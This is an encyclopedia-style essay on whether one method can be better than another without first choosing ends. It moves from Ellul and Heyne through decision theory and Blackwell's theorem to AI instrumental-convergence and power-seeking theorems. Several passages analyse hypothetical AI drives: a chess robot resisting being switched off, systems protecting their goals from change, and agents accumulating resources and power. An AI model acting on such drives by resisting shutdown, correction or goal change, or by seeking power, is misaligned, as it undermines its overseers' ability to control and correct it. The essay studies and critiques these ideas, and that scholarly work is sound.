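# Measuring technical superiority by means that serve almost any end

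## Whether a method can be better before anyone has chosen the ends

Technical superiority is the advantage that one method, tool or machine has over another at the same kind of work. Engineers and economists usually express it as efficiency. A method is more efficient if it yields more of a result from the same resources, or the same result from fewer. Philosophers of technology, economists and, more recently, theorists of artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether people must choose ends before they can make such a comparison. Some hold that which method is better is a matter of fact that can be calculated. Others reply that "better" means nothing until somebody says what the method is for. An intermediate view is that certain means, such as money, energy, information and power, help with nearly any purpose, so a method that supplies more of them can be better whatever the purpose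 turns out to be.

A *final end* is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A comparison is *ends-independent* if it holds whatever the final ends are, so that no one has to choose, weight or average them.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the first view its best-known form in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954. His term "technique" covers ways of organising work as well as machines. *Ellul and Technique*, an introduction to his thought, gives his definition of it as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have reached by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency (for a given stage of development)". On this account nobody really chooses between techniques. Specialists measure and compare the available methods to find "the one best way", and people adopt it as a matter of course. Because the definition is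 tied to a stage of development, the best way can change from one century to the next and the search never ends, but Ellul holds that there is a single best way for any given stock of knowledge.

The economist Paul Heyne made a strong form of the objection from ends in his entry on efficiency for Econlib, an online economics reference. He argued that efficiency relates the value of ends to the value of means, so it can't be measured by physical quantities alone. By the laws of thermodynamics, everything that goes into a process comes out in some form, so in purely physical terms every process is perfectly efficient. An engineer who prefers one machine to another because it delivers more work per unit of energy is counting only the *useful* work, and deciding what is useful is a value judgment. Heyne therefore called the phrase "technical efficiency" meaningless. An old filament bulb, for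 example, turns most of its electricity into heat however it is used, which makes it a wasteful lamp but a good heater for a box of chicks.

If efficiency needs valuations, somebody has to decide whose valuations count and how much. Heyne used money as the measure, so a piece of land is in its most efficient use when it goes to whoever will pay most for it. His example is a mountain in Pennsylvania where people shot hawks. In the 1930s a small group of hawk lovers bought it and made it a sanctuary, and Heyne took their winning bid to show that this was its most efficient use. He admitted that his measure counts only the valuations of people who are willing and able to pay, but he argued that every concept of efficiency has to use some measure of value and that this one works.

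The objection is right that ranking methods by "efficiency" requires a valuation, but the ranking doesn't necessarily change when the valuation does. A formula can contain a variable and still give the same answer for every value of that variable. If one method ranked higher under every valuation anyone could hold, people could prefer it without first settling on a valuation. We can't tell from any definition of efficiency whether such pairs of methods exist or how common they are.

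### Means that help with almost any end

The idea that some means serve nearly any purpose is centuries older than the argument about technology. In Part I of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined the power of a man as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The word "apparent" means that the good can be whatever looks good to the person concerned. Hobbes counted strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers. He called riches, reputation, friends and good luck instrumental, because people acquire them through their natural powers or by fortune and use them to acquire more. Power therefore builds on itself, like a falling body gathering speed. But the definition gives no way to measure whether a rich man without friends has more power than a poor man with many.

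Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied the idea to machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems will model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and protect them from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, took an intelligent system to be anything that acts in the ways most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or internal machinery. His example was a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to gather space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps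 with "almost all goals".

The means serve "almost" any end because there are exceptions. Omohundro described a system whose utility is the length of time its own stored utility function has the value zero. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is.) That system does best by tampering with its goals, whereas nearly every other system has reason to protect its own. He also pointed out that realistic agents have more than one goal. If the robot is to play checkers as well as chess, it must weight the two games against each other before it can decide what to do next. More energy and matter would help it with both games, but no amount of either would determine which game to play.

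The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this claim the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and later writers usually cite his wording. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values makes an agent more likely to reach its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such a good raises the chances of success but does not guarantee it. A wide range of goals may fall well short of all goals, and the range of situations is a separate limit, because something that helps with nearly every goal in one setting may be useless in another. The thesis also compares only having a good with lacking it. It implies that more money is better than less and more information is better than less, but not whether a given sum of money is better than a given piece of information.

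Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes the combination as humility about a superintelligence's ends without humility about its means.

A *convergent instrumental good*, then, is a means that helps with a wide range of final ends. Bostrom named five, and attached exceptions to most of them:

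- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal, though software that can copy itself has less reason to protect any particular copy.
- Keeping one's present final goals, since an agent that loses them will stop serving them.
- Better reasoning and more information. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little of either. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
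- Better technology, such as faster algorithms, or engineering that builds more things from less material and energy.
- Resources. With mature technology, space, time, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. An agent that lacks the technology to use them, or that arrives after rivals have claimed everything, may find the effort not worth its cost.

Later writers have added keeping one's options open to the list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of these goods can be grouped under power, since staying alive leaves an agent with some power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and better reasoning add to it. This brings the list back to Hobbes, but it risks circularity. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who says power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If "power"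 simply means whatever helps with most objectives, then it is trivially a convergent good, and the substantive question is which concrete things confer it.

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's thesis concerns how AI systems will behave rather than what would be useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits the thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that several things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad attacks the step from usefulness to pursuit, and even more the step to pursuit on a catastrophic scale. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness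 and the law. A ranking of means needs only Goal Realization, since the money would be useful to him whether or not he was willing to steal it.

Bostrom himself raises a more direct difficulty. Of his five goods, better technology is the closest to technical superiority, and he defines it as more efficient ways of turning inputs into "valued outputs", which is nearly Heyne's formula. His example is the Luddites, the English handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms raised the economic efficiency of textile production, but the weavers expected them to make their skills worthless and so may have had good instrumental reasons to resist. Bostrom concludes that to count better technology as a convergent good, one must assess its costs and benefits in a particular social context and "with reference to some specified agents' final values".

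Weavers objected to the mechanised loom because other people would own it, not because it made less cloth in an hour. A weaver who could have had the only one in the county might well have taken it. Much of the disagreement over whether the loom was better goes away if we compare how useful each means would be to the same agent in the same surroundings. Some disagreement remains, because a weaver who valued hand work for its own sake would refuse the machine even as a gift. Bostrom lists a final value of this sort among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology.

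### Better for every end, for most ends, or on one scale

People who appeal to all-purpose means may be claiming that one method is better than another for every end, for most ends, or on a single scale. These three claims need different evidence. To distinguish them, suppose that three methods serve three ends to the following degrees, where a higher score is better.

| Method | End 1 | End 2 | End 3 |
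|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B beats C for every end, so B *dominates* C. One means dominates another if it is at least as good for every end and better for at least one. Anyone who cares about only one of the three ends, or about any mixture of them, therefore prefers B to C. The scores need not be comparable across ends, because dominance depends only on the order within each column.

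A beats B for two of the three ends, so whether A is better overall depends on the weights. If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, adding up to 1, A's weighted total exceeds B's by 4*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ − 3*w*₃. With equal weights, A wins by about 6.3 to 5. If Ends 1 and 2 share their weight equally, B overtakes A once End 3 carries more than 7/13 of the total (about 54 per cent), and C overtakes A beyond 9/13 (about 69 per cent). B dominates C, so C never overtakes B under any weights. This rules out three of the six possible orders of the methods and leaves the other three open.

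Dominance is enough to refute the general objection that no method is better than another until someone has chosen the ends. That objection is a universal claim, so one real pair like B and C disproves it. Decision theorists have proofs of this kind for extra options and for free information, under idealised conditions. But dominance can hold only for ends that concern what a method brings about, not the use of the method itself. A person whose final end is that people go on using method C will rank C first, just as the devoted hand weaver keeps the hand loom.

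Dominance also fails to give Ellul the "one best way" he needs, which would have to be at least as good as every competing method. In the example, methods A and B both remain, and neither dominates the other. Dominance here yields only a *partial ranking*, one that leaves some pairs unranked.

The claim about most ends is the closest to Bostrom's wording, and researchers have tried to make it exact with a family of theorems about power-seeking in AI. It is a good guide for anyone who must act without knowing the ends. A parent can sensibly save money for a newborn without knowing what the child will want at thirty. But the claim answers the objection from ends less well than dominance does. Someone who cares only about End 3 is right to choose B over A, and learning that A serves most other ends gives that person no reason to switch. The verdict also depends on how the ends are counted. Suppose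 End 3 is public health, and someone splits it into three ends, the health of children, of adults and of the old, with the same scores on each. A now beats B on two ends out of five instead of two out of three, although neither method has changed. Tarsney counts by imagining goals drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. This is principled, but it is still an assumption about ends, so the result is not strictly independent of them.

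A single scale would give Ellul nearly everything he wanted, because every method would get a number and any two could be compared. The objection from ends is also strongest against a single scale. Adding up a row of the table requires deciding how many points on End 1 are worth a point on End 3, which is again a choice of ends, now in numerical form. The same decision arises as soon as the chess robot starts playing checkers too. An index of power, wealth or general capability escapes the objection only if its weights come from something other than a view about which ends matter more. The prices in Heyne's auction fail this test because they come from the bidders' ends, weighted by how much money each bidder can spend on them.

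## Options and information, which serve every end

Decision theorists can prove dominance, the strictest claim about all-purpose means, in two cases. Whatever an agent wants, it is at least as well placed as before if it gains options while keeping all its old ones, or if it gets information without giving anything up. The proofs are short, and most of the dispute is about how often real money, machines and reports meet the proofs' conditions.

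### Adding options without losing any

Tarsney works with decision trees, which map the choices and chance events that an agent may face. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, while fixed probabilities determine the branch at each chance node. Every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. A strategy specifies how the agent will choose at each choice node, possibly at random. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, called a *lottery*. A position in the tree amounts to a set of lotteries, and the agent selects one by adopting a strategy.

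The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's ends, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, under three conditions. The draw treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. The draw also gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and it has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because such an agent would have no goals.

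Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. His simplest version of "wider" is *inclusion*: a position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one besides. His Proposition 1 is that an agent with random ends is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. The argument takes three steps:

1. Whatever lottery the agent would choose in the smaller position is also there in the larger one. No utility function can make the larger position worse.
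2. Some utility functions make it strictly better. Agents can mix strategies at random, so the lotteries of the smaller position form a solid shape without dents, and a flat surface can separate any extra lottery from that shape. The tilt of the surface translates into utilities for the outcomes. An agent with those utilities prefers the extra lottery to everything in the smaller position.
3. Slight changes to those utilities leave the preference in place, so a whole region of utility functions shares it, and the draw gives that region some probability. All remaining agents either prefer the larger position too or are indifferent and toss a coin. The chance of choosing the larger position is therefore above one half.

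Steps 1 and 2 establish dominance without using probabilities over ends. The random draw matters only in step 3, where Tarsney turns the ranking into a prediction about behaviour. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to draw ends at random can still accept that the larger position is better.

An agent may gain nothing from a larger position that merely includes the smaller one, because it may not prefer any of the added lotteries. Tarsney's stronger relation, *interiority*, rules this out. It requires that the agent can take any lottery from the smaller position, shift its probabilities slightly in any way, and still have a lottery available in the larger position. By Proposition 2, an agent with random ends will then choose the larger position with probability 1. The agent can improve on its best lottery in the smaller position by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less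 to one it likes more, and the larger position offers the resulting lottery. Only agents who are indifferent between all outcomes would not gain, and the random draw of ends excludes them.

Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position the agent can only wait for chance, which gives each outcome a probability of one third. In a strong position it can raise any outcome to one half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 from the weak position and 0.625 from the strong one. Tarsney points out that an agent will run some risk to reach a stronger position. In this example every agent, whatever its utilities, would accept a 10 per cent chance of the outcome it likes least in return for a 90 per cent chance of the strong position. The exact limit is one in nine for the agent with least to gain, which likes two of the outcomes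 equally and dislikes only the third. If the agent could raise the probability of only one particular outcome, its options would widen by inclusion but not by interiority, and an agent that disliked that outcome most would run no risk to get them.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to interiority, because having more of them makes an agent more likely to achieve whatever goals it has. He admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Money would have to improve the odds of every outcome, including those that money can't buy, and having it could not rule out any outcome, such as a life without relatives asking for money. The relation also fails when an agent can already guarantee an outcome, since no resource can improve on certainty. Survival fits inclusion more easily, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually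 get the same lottery by doing nothing.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that results of this sort are circular. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he says that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without sacrificing anything, the thesis is easy to prove and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that Gallow's definition refers to the ends an agent happens to have, whereas inclusion and interiority are defined without reference to ends. He grants that his proofs are elementary, but they show that agents will make sacrifices and take risks for power, and they also apply to more specific goods such as survival and information.

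The charge matters little here, since a single case of dominance refutes the general objection from ends, however easy it is to prove. But propositions this easy to prove don't establish whether a given machine or sum of money adds options without removing any, which is what an engineer would want to know.

Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely if ever face choices that inclusion or interiority can rank, because nearly every action closes off some options. A firm that buys a faster lathe, for example, has less cash and less floor space. He defends the results as useful approximations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games. He then turns to looser relations that compare the width of two ranges of lotteries, regardless of which outcomes they favour.

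The proofs also assume that the agent is certain it will keep maximising the same utilities. A smoker trying to quit does better without cigarettes in the house, because she doesn't trust her later self to leave the extra option alone. Tarsney accepts that agents with preferences about their own actions, like the devoted hand weaver, are another exception.

### Comparing sources of information

Information is the best candidate for an option that adds strategies without removing any, because an agent that receives a report can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility, and Tarsney treats this result as closely related to inclusion. However, the agent has to know how reliable the report is, since someone who mistakes a poor test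 for a good one can easily lose by trusting it.

Information may still have no value for a particular decision. In an exercise from Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, an agent guesses which of two equally likely states holds, using a test that is right 75 per cent of the time. A second, independent run of the test does not make the guess more accurate on average. If the two runs agree, the guess is right 90 per cent of the time, and if they disagree, it is right half the time, so the average is still 75 per cent. The second run does help when one kind of mistake is, for example, four times as bad as the other.

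David Blackwell showed in papers of 1951 and 1953 that one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. This means that someone could produce the second source by adding random noise to the first source's reports. Whoever adds the noise sees only the report, so the rule for adding it must be the same whatever the true state is.

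Suppose a factory checks parts for faults with a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, for faulty and sound parts alike. If a clerk flips a quarter of the reports at random, it becomes a 70 per cent test, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. In general, to lower a test's accuracy from *q* to *r*, where *r* is at least one half, the clerk flips a share (*q* − *r*)/(2*q* − 1) of the reports at random.

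One half of the theorem is easy to prove. An inspector with the 90 per cent test can flip a quarter of its reports at random, which lowers its accuracy to 70 per cent, and then act as an inspector with the 70 per cent test would. She can therefore do at least as well as that inspector in any decision, whatever is at stake.

Liang proves the other half with the same geometry that Tarsney uses. Any plan for acting on a test's reports fixes the probability of each action when the part is faulty and when it is sound. If test B is not a garbling of test A, someone with B can achieve at least one pattern of these probabilities that no one with A can. The patterns open to A's owner form a solid shape without dents, so a flat surface separates the new pattern from them, and the surface's tilt gives the payoffs of a decision in which B does better. Better information therefore amounts to more options,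 in the sense of more ways to fit one's actions to the facts. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) proves the same equivalence for decisions with infinitely many possible actions.

Blackwell's theorem is a better answer to the charge of tautology than Tarsney's propositions are, because it equates two conditions that are not obviously equivalent in advance. The first, "at least as useful in every decision", covers infinitely many possible sets of payoffs. The second, "a garbling", concerns error rates, so an engineer can check it with a little algebra and without asking what anyone wants.

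The ranking does not depend on the agent's starting beliefs either. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) show in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that a suitable change in the payoffs can offset any change in those beliefs. So if a source is better for all payoffs under one set of beliefs that rules nothing out, it is better under every set of beliefs.

### Two tests that no one can rank for every purpose

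For many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose Test 1 catches every fault but raises a false alarm for 40 per cent of sound parts, while Test 2 never raises a false alarm but misses 40 per cent of faults. If half of all parts are faulty, both tests are right 80 per cent of the time.

Adding noise to Test 2 cannot turn it into Test 1. Test 2 raises an alarm for some faulty parts and gives others a clean report. Test 1 never misses a fault, so a clerk using Test 2's reports to imitate it would have to change every clean report to an alarm. Every sound part would then get an alarm too. By the same argument in reverse, Test 2 is not a garbling of Test 1.

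Blackwell's theorem then implies that each test is better than the other for some decisions, and such decisions are easy to find. A miss is a faulty part that the inspector passes, and a false alarm is a sound part that she scraps. The table gives the average cost per part when she uses each test as well as possible, which may mean ignoring it.

| Test | Miss costs 10, false alarm 1 | Both cost 1 | Miss costs 1, false alarm 10 |
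|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 per cent test | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 90 per cent test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Test 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Test 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, Test 1 costs an average of 0.2 per part because it wrongly condemns a fifth of all parts. Test 2 passes faulty parts that make up a fifth of the total, so following it costs an average of 2 per part. Scrapping everything costs only 0.5 per part, so Test 2 is worthless to the inspector. If the two costs are swapped, Test 2 costs 0.2 per part and Test 1 is worthless. An aircraft maker and a maker of cheap toys could therefore disagree about which test is better without either being wrong.

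A more accurate test is not always more useful. The 90 per cent test is right more often than Test 1, but it is useless when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, because its clean reports are wrong one time in ten, which is too often to rely on them. It must do at least as well as the 70 per cent test in every column, and it does.

A third test could dominate both Test 1 and Test 2 by identifying 60 per cent of faulty parts and 60 per cent of sound ones with certainty and marking the rest as unclear. An inspector who treats "unclear" as an alarm has Test 1, and one who treats it as a clean report has Test 2. The third test is the least informative test that dominates both. Bertschinger and Rauh show that such a test exists for any two sources of information when there are only two possible states, but may not exist when there are three or more.

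More states make dominance harder to achieve in another way. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives an example with a normal state and two conditions to diagnose. One source is better than its rival at diagnosing each condition separately, but the rival is not a garbling of it. Imitating both of the rival's diagnoses at once would require using the same signals twice. The shares needed add up to 1.38, but their total cannot exceed 1. A buyer who checks a scanner one disease at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that it is better for every purpose.

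Prices raise a similar difficulty, because information, like options, is rarely free. The 90 per cent test saves 0.4 per part when both errors cost the same and nothing in the other two columns, so with any fee it is a bad purchase for some inspectors. But if the 90 per cent and 70 per cent tests cost the same to buy and run, anyone who has to choose one of them can take the 90 per cent test without loss. This case is more realistic than Good's, since people often choose between two instruments at similar prices and seldom get one for free.

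Economists have looked for orders that rank more pairs than Blackwell's. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, study one that the statistician Erich Lehmann introduced in 1988. Lehmann's order ranks more pairs because a source has to be better only in decisions where states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions work better in higher states, as when a doctor gives a larger dose for a more serious illness. With two states, it is the same as Blackwell's order, so it can't rank Tests 1 and 2 either.

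Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, changes the decision instead. The decision maker sees the results for a whole population rather than one case, and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome among the possibilities those results leave open. The resulting order also ranks more pairs than Blackwell's, and it ranks Tests 1 and 2 equally. If Test 1 raises an alarm for 70 per cent of a large batch, or Test 2 for 30 per cent, an inspector who knows the test's error rates can work out that half the batch is faulty. This is enough to decide whether to recall the batch, but it doesn't help her decide which parts to scrap.

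Yang and Yang (2026) show in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that such extensions have a limit. If agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, no order that ranks more pairs than Blackwell's keeps both of his descriptions, one in terms of usefulness and the other in terms of added information. A cleverer definition of "more informative" is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps in the ranking unless it drops some of the purposes that information might serve.

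### When other people react

So far, outcomes have depended only on the agent's choices and chance. Tarsney's chance nodes have fixed probabilities, and a faulty part stays faulty whoever tests it. But other people may change their behavior when they learn something or find out what the agent can do, and then both results can fail.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community that could pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future state was coming. He asked how much the community would be justified in paying and answered "NONE" (quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus*, 2009). Public news can even do harm if it comes before people can insure one another. Suppose that hail will destroy one of two farmers' crops, each worth 100, and neither knows whose. If they agree to share the surviving crop, each is sure of 50. But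 if a forecaster announces which field the hail will hit before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share and the other is ruined. If they both dislike risk, both would prefer that there be no announcement, although either would gain by hearing the forecast alone and in secret.

This does not contradict Good or Blackwell. The announcement gave the farmers information but took away a lottery each had before, 50 for certain, so inclusion fails and the proofs no longer apply.

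Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues more broadly that when a collapse is permanent, as in bankruptcy or sovereign default, more precise public information makes it more likely, because people switch abruptly to destructive behaviour once their confidence drops below a threshold. For example, if depositors think a bank is 60 per cent likely to be sound, and would all withdraw their money if that figure fell below 50, the bank survives as long as they receive no news. A perfectly accurate audit would create a 40 per cent chance of bad news, which would cause a run and end the bank.

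But the effect depends on how confident depositors are at the start. If they are only 40 per cent confident, they are already running, and the same audit gives the bank a 40 per cent chance of rescue. Kirk states the result for beliefs on both sides of the threshold, which seems too strong. The more modest conclusion, that precise news can destroy an institution that would have survived without it, is still correct.

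Extra options can hurt as well. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer may gain strength by visibly giving up freedom of choice. A shopkeeper who can open her safe at any hour is a good target for a robber with a gun. If she fits a time lock that she cannot override and puts up a notice about it, the robber has nothing to gain by threatening her. Giving up the option makes her safer because robbers knew she had it. An override that no robber suspected would do her no harm, and she could use it if she locked her keys inside.

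## The power-seeking theorems and what is better for most ends

An agent can seldom gain options without giving up others. Suppose the owner of a workshop has to buy one of two presses before she knows which of four parts will fetch the best price. One press makes only part A, while the more flexible one can make B, C or D but not A. Neither press dominates the other, because the first is better if A fetches the best price and the second is better otherwise. Most people who knew nothing more about the market would still buy the flexible one.

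Computer scientists have proved results about AI agents that might justify such a choice. Thorstad and others call these results power-seeking theorems. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Some researchers had predicted that intelligent machines would seek power whatever their objectives, and others had replied that those researchers were attributing human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues asked what an agent would do if it pursued its objective perfectly, and for how many objectives a given action would be best. Their theorems replace "better for every end" with "better for most ends".

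### POWER as an average over ends

The agent in these theorems acts in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states and actions. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, and an action is a move in one direction. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function *R* represents the agent's ends by giving each state a number, which the agent collects for every time step it spends there.

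The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ at one half, a reward counts for half as much if it comes one step later and a quarter as much if two steps later. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The optimal value of a state is the highest discounted total the agent can expect to collect from there under any policy.

Turner and colleagues follow philosophers who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore average the optimal value of a state over many reward functions, with two corrections:

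POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the optimal value of state *s*, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per time step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. Suppose an agent is in a final state, which it can never leave, and collects 0.6 per step. With γ at 0.9, its total is 6. Subtracting the present 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again.

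If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a final state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can step from a state to any of *n* states and stay there, that state has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1), the average of the largest of *n* such numbers. This is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

POWER also depends on how patient the agent is. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online explanation of the theory, Turner imagines two roommates who agree that one will choose where they eat ice cream today and the other will choose where they live next year. The first has more POWER if γ is close to 0, and the second has more if γ is close to 1.

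POWER ranks all positions by giving each one a number, with weights that come from the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that the ranking depends heavily on this distribution. If it contains only a reward function that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. The objection from ends therefore applies to POWER as it does to any other single scale.

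### Swapping rewards between states

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by making a claim about all of them. They take any distribution and swap which states get which rewards, in every possible way. They then compare two states by counting how many of the resulting distributions give each one more POWER than the other. The first state has at least as much POWER as the second "for most distributions" if its count is never lower, whichever distribution they start from. They define "optimal for most reward functions" in the same way. A distribution may consist of a single reward function, so the definition also covers an agent whose ends are known exactly.

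A position wins or ties the vote if its options contain a copy of the other position's options. An option here is the discounted time the agent would spend in each state under some policy. Going right contains a copy of going left if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every left option into a right option. Going right is then optimal for most reward functions, if the agent has no other way into either part of the environment. It also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, if the agent cannot return to the fork after going left.

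The proof takes any assignment of rewards that makes left the better choice and exchanges the rewards of the paired states. The agent can now earn on the right whatever it could have earned on the left, while the left offers only what part of the right offered before, so right is now the better choice. Two different assignments never turn into the same one, so each assignment that favors left is matched with a separate one that favors right.

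Tarsney's inclusion required the larger position to offer every lottery the smaller one offered. A copy can consist of entirely different outcomes, so the theorem covers the two presses. The verdict has exceptions for the same reason, since an owner with orders for part A cannot fill them with part B.

### One outcome against three

In the smallest interesting case, an agent at a fork can go left to a single final state, or right to a point where it chooses among three final states. There is no discounting, so only the long-run average reward matters, not what the agent collects on the way. The agent's choice is the same as the one between the two presses, with prices as rewards.

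If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the largest, so right is optimal with probability 3/4. The best reward on the right averages 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the only reward on the left.

The same result follows by counting, without probabilities. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The largest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18. Swapping the left state's reward with that of each right-hand state in turn changes each of the 6 into three of the 18.

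The two figures of 3/4 agree only because the rewards are uniform. The probability is how often right is better, and the average best reward helps to show by how much. If we square every reward, the order does not change, so right is still optimal with probability 3/4, but the average best reward on the right falls to 3/5, against 1/3 on the left. With uniform prices, the single press is better for the owner a quarter of the time, by an average of 0.2. The flexible press is better the rest of the time, by an average of 0.4.

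The difference is greater when there are more outcomes. Turner gives a position in noughts and crosses in which five moves end the game at once, while a sixth keeps five other endings open. If all ten endings are equally likely to be the best, a patient agent has a 50 per cent chance of preferring the sixth move and a 10 per cent chance of preferring each of the others. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

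### Better positions that most agents should not seek

An agent sometimes does better by going where it has less POWER. If it never did, the theorems would be trivial. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment whose figures also fit the following case. A woman looking for work can drive straight to a town with two employers, or she can go first to an island with a third employer and take a ferry from there to the town. The island has a POWER of 3/4 and the town 2/3. But if only the jobs pay and she slightly prefers to start sooner, she should go by way of the island only if the island job is the best of the three, which has a probability of 1/3.

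Apart from the delay, the island offers everything the town does and one more job, so it is the better place to be, whatever she wants. But even a slight delay makes going there the wrong first step for two goals out of three. Calling a position or a machine better for most ends can mean that it is better to have or that it is worth getting. Whether it is worth getting depends on what it takes to get it and on where the agent starts. Turner remarks that most people who had to travel quickly to a random point on Earth would start by driving to the nearest airport. A traveller whose private jet could take off from home would have no reason to drive there.

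Having more options also does not guarantee more POWER or a better chance of being optimal unless the copy condition holds. In one of Turner's examples, rewards tend to lie near the top of their range and the agent discounts the future. A dead end is then optimal for about 91 per cent of reward functions, even though the other route leaves a choice open.

### Resources, imperfect agents and trained agents

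Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier set of theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015). Thorstad restates their model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from each region over a finite number of time steps. At every step the agent assigns resources to regions and saves whatever it does not spend. Some plans, which Thorstad calls cheap lunches, return all the resources the agent puts into a region and sometimes yield more.

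Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three results about cheap lunches. An agent that does not care about a region loses no utility by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would let it gain utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This is also true when the agent does care about the region, provided it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

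They illustrated the results with a universe made of bits. The agent values bits set to 1, with a different weight for each region. It can gain a unit of energy by permanently scrambling a 1, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it gives one region a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1. Each time it scrambles a 1 in the second region to set a bit in the first, it gains 2 for every remaining time step. An agent with the opposite weights would move energy the other way, but energy is useful to both agents.

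This comes closer to dominance than Turner's results do. An agent in the model can always leave resources unspent, so having more of them cannot make it worse off. But that follows from how Benson-Tilsen and Soares set up the model, and Turner objects that they assume too much, because it is not clear what counts as a resource or why an agent's utility must depend on resources at all. His own theorems start from only states and rewards, but they require him to count states, which isn't necessary to see that energy is useful in the universe of bits.

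The other main extension concerns agents that do not act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It calls a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, for every setting that leads the procedure to choose from the first set, swapping parts of that setting makes it choose from the second. If each such setting has *n* swapped versions that lead to the second set, and no two settings share any of these versions, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

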